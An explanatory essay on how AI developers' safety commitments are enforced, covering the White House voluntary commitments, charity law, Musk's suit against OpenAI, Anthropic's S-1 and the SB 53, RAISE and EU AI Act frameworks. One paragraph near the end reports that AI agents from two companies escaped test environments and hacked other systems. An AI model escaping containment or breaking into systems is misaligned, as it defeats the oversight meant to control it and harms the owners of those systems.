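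Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration that July. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024, but nobody had the job of checking whether any of them kept the commitments. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and help with problems such as climate change.

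In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. Protecting model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

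The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, and IBM 53%. Eight others scored between 37% and 50%. Apple, which had signed only five months earlier, scored 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding reports of flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. The highest average, 92% for labelling, is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models mostly got full marks.

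A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three indicators on model weights, so secrecy can hardly explain all the zeros.

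Vague wording made some points easy to earn. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, since the White House had not defined what protecting children required. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

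The White House also changed the wording between the first two groups of signatories. The July commitments covered models more powerful than the industry's current best, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. If a company two years behind the leaders released its strongest model yet, all eight commitments would apply under the September text and none under the July text.

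Critics can use a change like this only if they notice it, so several groups monitor what developers publish. METR collects frontier safety frameworks, ConductAtlas records edits to company policies, and the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, monitors AI companies' websites and publicises the changes it considers important. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its transparency pages. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. In July 2026 Anthropic was still reporting there on its "voluntary commitments", but it organised the report by subject because its promises to different bodies overlapped. That is reasonable, though it makes the original eight commitments harder to check individually.

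Pressure worked in that case partly because Anthropic gave up almost nothing by replying. Google's employees won a much bigger concession in 2018 when they threatened to leave, but critics could not get Google to restore its pledge not to build weapons after the company dropped it in 2025.

### Charity law and OpenAI's mission

A charity's directors must pursue its stated purpose, but the members of the public it is meant to benefit usually can't sue them if they don't. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents those people. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Either official would have to show that OpenAI's directors had neglected the mission or diverted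 charitable assets from it, which is hard when the mission is as broad as benefiting humanity.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, on certain conditions. OpenAI had to keep its safety committee under the nonprofit, and the committee had to be able to stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds permitted it. This protects the public somewhat against changes of wording, because OpenAI could loosen every threshold in its Preparedness Framework without reducing the committee's power. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings. Within a year, at least one other director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which partly answers Ebrahim's complaint that the same people sat on both boards.

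The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement that either side can take to a San Francisco court. OpenAI must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission and meet the attorney general's staff regularly. Before the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation can change, the nonprofit must approve the change and give California 21 days' notice. The attorney general can then hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement doesn't let him veto it, but the notice period gives him enough time to prepare a lawsuit.

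None of this settles what the mission means. California's agreement refers to the mission "as currently codified" in the nonprofit's certificate, without quoting or defining it. Delaware's announcement describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter its lawyers wrote to California that May, describes the mission in three ways: "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity", "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity" and "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity".

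These differences could decide a real case. If another company were about to build AGI more safely, OpenAI could fulfill the first version of its mission by stopping its own work and helping that company. Under the other two versions, the mission is to build AGI, and only the second explicitly requires the AGI to be safe. An attorney general who wanted to enforce the mission would first have to argue about which version applies, and OpenAI could reinterpret the same words without giving notice.

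The agreements give more force to the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI. California requires the company to publish the Charter, and Delaware's conditions include using the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. OpenAI therefore cannot simply treat the Charter as replaced by its 2026 principles. An attorney general could ask how the company still uses it. The promise to stop competing would be much harder to enforce because its conditions are so loose.

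### Musk's lawsuit

As a donor, Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He had given about $38 million and claimed to have done so on the terms that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. Those terms were far more precise than OpenAI's mission, but Musk had no written contract. Fortune (2025) reported that when the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, asked why, Musk's lawyer replied that Musk's relationship with Sam Altman had been "built on trust".

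In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial. She called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. That October, OpenAI (2025) asked her to decide the main claims without a trial. It argued that the commitments in its certificate and Charter were "general purposes", which apply to every donation and give no individual donor a right to sue. It also argued that Altman's statement that he was "enthusiastic" about the nonprofit structure expressed a feeling and was too vague to count as fraud.

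OpenAI reasonably argued that if general purposes gave every donor a right to sue, a large charity could be sued by thousands of people with different ideas about its mission. But under this argument, enforcement would fall almost entirely to attorneys general, who have limited staff and many other charities to supervise. California had also refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf.

Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial anyway in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk could not sue because he had given the money through an intermediary. She also cited a private note from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that if they became a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a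 lie". MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reports that at the end of April the two sides were still disputing whether OpenAI had "solicited" Musk's donations under a California statute.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. Musk had three years to bring the claims (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had argued that this period began no later than 2019, when it created its for-profit arm. Musk, who sued in 2024, said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI's lawyer called the result substantive, on the grounds that Musk had held back the claims to use against a competitor (Daily Journal, *Jurors never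 reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). No appeal court seems to have ruled since.

A time limit on lawsuits makes it hard to enforce a promise that a company has changed gradually. If a donor sues after the first small change, the company can say that nothing important has happened. If the donor waits until the change is obvious, the company can argue that the time limit started with the first change and has run out. This defence is stronger if the company announced the change openly, because the donor cannot claim not to have known. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to keep nonprofits to their purposes.

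### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic, like OpenAI's for-profit arm, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, including a public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated benefit is to be "responsible" in how it develops and maintains advanced AI, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

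Under Delaware law, only shareholders can enforce this balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model could not sue the company's directors for ignoring the public benefit. A qualifying shareholder would usually have to prove that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person could have approved their decision. Anthropic's directors could probably defend either pausing a model or releasing it under that standard.

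Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the public benefit stated in its charter. A shareholder could cite the old promise as evidence of what Anthropic once thought "responsible" meant, but the directors could answer that they had learned more since.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. State attorneys general have similar powers, and some states let consumers sue. The law allows "puffery", praise so general that nobody could prove it false or would reasonably rely on it.

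Regulators have used these rules against "AI washing", or false or exaggerated claims about AI. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent tests found that it was right 53% of the time on general text. In 2024 the FTC had challenged IntelliVision's claim that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias". Both cases would have been much weaker if the companies had used vague wording, such as "remarkably reliable" or "fairness for everyone".

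The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, brought similar cases. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges. Delphia claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system that picked investments, but it had not built such a system. In January 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation, which sold AI that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto claimed that its product removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders still needed human help.

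All these companies misdescribed what a product could do or how it worked at the time. A safety promise is usually about the future, so a company that breaks one has not necessarily lied. The regulator would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it continued to advertise it after breaking it. A regulator can therefore challenge "We test every model before release" more easily than "we will test every model", because one untested model on the market makes the first statement false.

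Rewording a promise protects a company only from then on. The FTC established this for privacy policies in 2004, in a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information, but later rewrote the policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC treated this as unlawful. In 2024 it warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to use more of people's data could be unfair or deceptive.

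The precedent would be harder to apply to a safety framework. Gateway's customers had handed over their data and could not take it back, but someone who subscribes to a chatbot because its developer promises outside tests can cancel if they find out the promise is gone. A business that signed a three-year contract because of that promise would have a better complaint.

Investors have to show that a statement was false or misleading and that it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Most also have to prove that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. American courts often reject claims based on general language. In 2019, for example, an appeal court ruled against investors in the insurer Cigna, which had told them that it had policies and procedures for complying with the law. The judges thought such generic statements would not lead investors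 to expect actual compliance.

Investors who buy shares in a company's first public sale have an easier case, since they can sue over a serious misstatement in the registration document without proving intent. Anthropic filed its registration document with the SEC on 26 October 2026.

### How Anthropic describes safety to investors

Anthropic calls its legal structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It created its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to "help ensure" that managers balance their goals responsibly. The trust is "intended to operate" independently. These phrases would be of very little use to a plaintiff. For example, a careless release would not prove that Anthropic's structure was inconsistent with a commitment to safety.

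Anthropic is much more exact about who controls it. The trust can generally elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Investors could check either statement against the legal documents and sue if it were false. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the exact statements about control give readers a better idea of the trust's power than the phrase "help ensure" does.

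Securities law encourages this combination of cautious promises and detailed warnings. A company rarely gets into trouble for warning investors about a risk, but it may if it leaves one out. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) describes a filing that says little about risks to everyone else. That focus is expected, because such a filing is meant to inform investors. Securities law lets investors recover money they lost because of a misleading statement, but it offers nothing to members of the public injured by the company's product.

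Before the filing, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) predicted that legal liability would make Anthropic describe its fears as ordinary business risks. Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, had just written publicly that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The prediction was partly right. Anthropic did mention existential risk in the filing, but Mowshowitz found the mentions brief and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also read the filing as making a slowdown depend on the whole industry. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next model on its own. It had promised investors less restraint than it later showed, which is safer than promising too much for a company that might have to defend its words in court.

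### Laws on published frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws that require developers to manage severe risks and document how they do it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the easiest to apply to a broken promise because it makes a large developer's own framework binding.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
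|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main targets | Companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | A framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries where needed; the full framework and model reports go to the EU's AI Office |
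| What they must follow | Their own framework | Their own framework | The Act, which they can satisfy by following the code |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general | The European Commission |

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and decides when to revise the framework. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The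 law also protects employees who report serious dangers, since they are often the only people who know that somebody skipped a test.

New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

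Someone enforcing SB 53 has to show what the framework required at the time and what the developer did, so the outcome can depend on how clearly the framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misaligned behaviour and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the text was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

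SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it discloses the change and the reasons for it within thirty days, but doesn't require those reasons to be good. A company could therefore drop a test, release a model the next day, and disclose the change a few weeks later. It would have to argue that the change took effect before it was disclosed, and the law is unclear on that point.

The penalties are also small for these companies. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, which is roughly $1 million every eight minutes. At that rate, three per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

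In the EU, a change of wording matters less because a developer's main duty comes from the AI Act rather than its own text. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. Companies that follow the code of practice also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can examine them, demand information and order changes. A developer that deleted its promise of outside tests would still have to explain how it knew the model was safe enough.

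The Commission may soon test these powers. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission was asking them how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the law's research exemption covered such tests. The AI Act does exempt research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it is less clear that the exemption covers an agent that has broken into somebody else's computers, especially if the same model is already on sale.

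### Whether binding promises reward writing less

Suppose one developer writes that outside experts will test every model, and another writes that it will arrange "appropriate" tests. Each then skips outside testing for a model. California could fine the first but would struggle to fine the second, even though the first had promised more. A company lawyer who saw this would advise against detailed promises, and the public could end up with worse frameworks than the voluntary ones it had before.

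Anthropic has separated its legal duties from its wider promises. Its transparency pages list a "Frontier Compliance Framework" beside the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic introduced the framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, and described the older policy as voluntary. The split lets Anthropic promise more in the voluntary policy without risking a fine for every missed goal. It also means that California may not be able to enforce the better-known document, though the ban on misleading statements applies to what Anthropic claims in either.

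SB 53 sets the subjects a framework must cover, so a developer can't comply if it leaves out security or thresholds. This seems to have some effect, since Meta added 57 commitments to its framework in 2026, by Zhu's count, although the law was probably not the only reason. But a developer can still cover every required subject with hedges such as "may" and "where appropriate".

People sometimes keep promises they would not make legally binding, so it is too dismissive to reply that such promises were never worth much. Nobody could enforce Google's refusal to build weapons, yet the company seems to have lost a large contract because of it.

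The best response is to put a minimum standard in the law, as the EU does and as New York nearly did. If every developer must show that its model's risks are acceptable, it still has that duty after deleting a detailed promise, and detailed promises become a convenient way to prove compliance. The objection is that officials must then judge which risks are acceptable, with less technical knowledge than the companies they regulate. California avoided this by enforcing each company's own judgement, so it has to accept that some companies will commit to very little.

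### One vague promise and one precise promise

The invented company with the "careful AI" policy made a vague promise, "Careful AI guides everything we do", and a precise one, that outside experts will test every new model before release. Suppose the company is large enough for SB 53 to apply, sells its models in the EU and belongs to a charity whose mission is careful AI. It releases a model that no outsider has tested. The last column of the table covers the case where the company changed "will" to "may" in the precise promise a week before the release and told nobody.

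| Route | Vague promise | Precise promise, still in force | Precise promise, weakened a week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Critics can call the release careless, and the company can disagree | Anyone can ask for the test report | A tracker can publish both texts and the dates |
| Charity law | The attorney general must show that the directors neglected the mission | The broken promise is evidence of neglect | The timing is evidence too, but the directors can give reasons for the change |
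| Deceptive statements | Puffery | Deceptive if the company advertised the tests while skipping them | New customers have no case; a customer who had already signed a long contract might |
| SB 53 | Nothing to break, if the framework covers the required subjects | A fine of up to $1 million | Probably lawful, if the company publishes the change and a reason within thirty days |
| EU law | The company must still show that the risks are acceptable | The missing test is evidence against it | The company must still show that the risks are acceptable |

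Changing the promise the week before the release makes the biggest legal difference in California, where it turns what would have been a clear violation into a probably lawful change. It makes little difference in the EU. It may even hurt the company's reputation, since withdrawing a promise just before it would have applied looks worse than having dropped it a year earlier.

The company could close most of this gap itself by adding one sentence to its policy: "No weakening of this policy takes effect until 90 days after we publish it." It could still weaken the policy, or delete that sentence, but only after giving 90 days' notice. Under SB 53, releasing the untested model a week after changing "will" to "may" would then breach the company's own framework.
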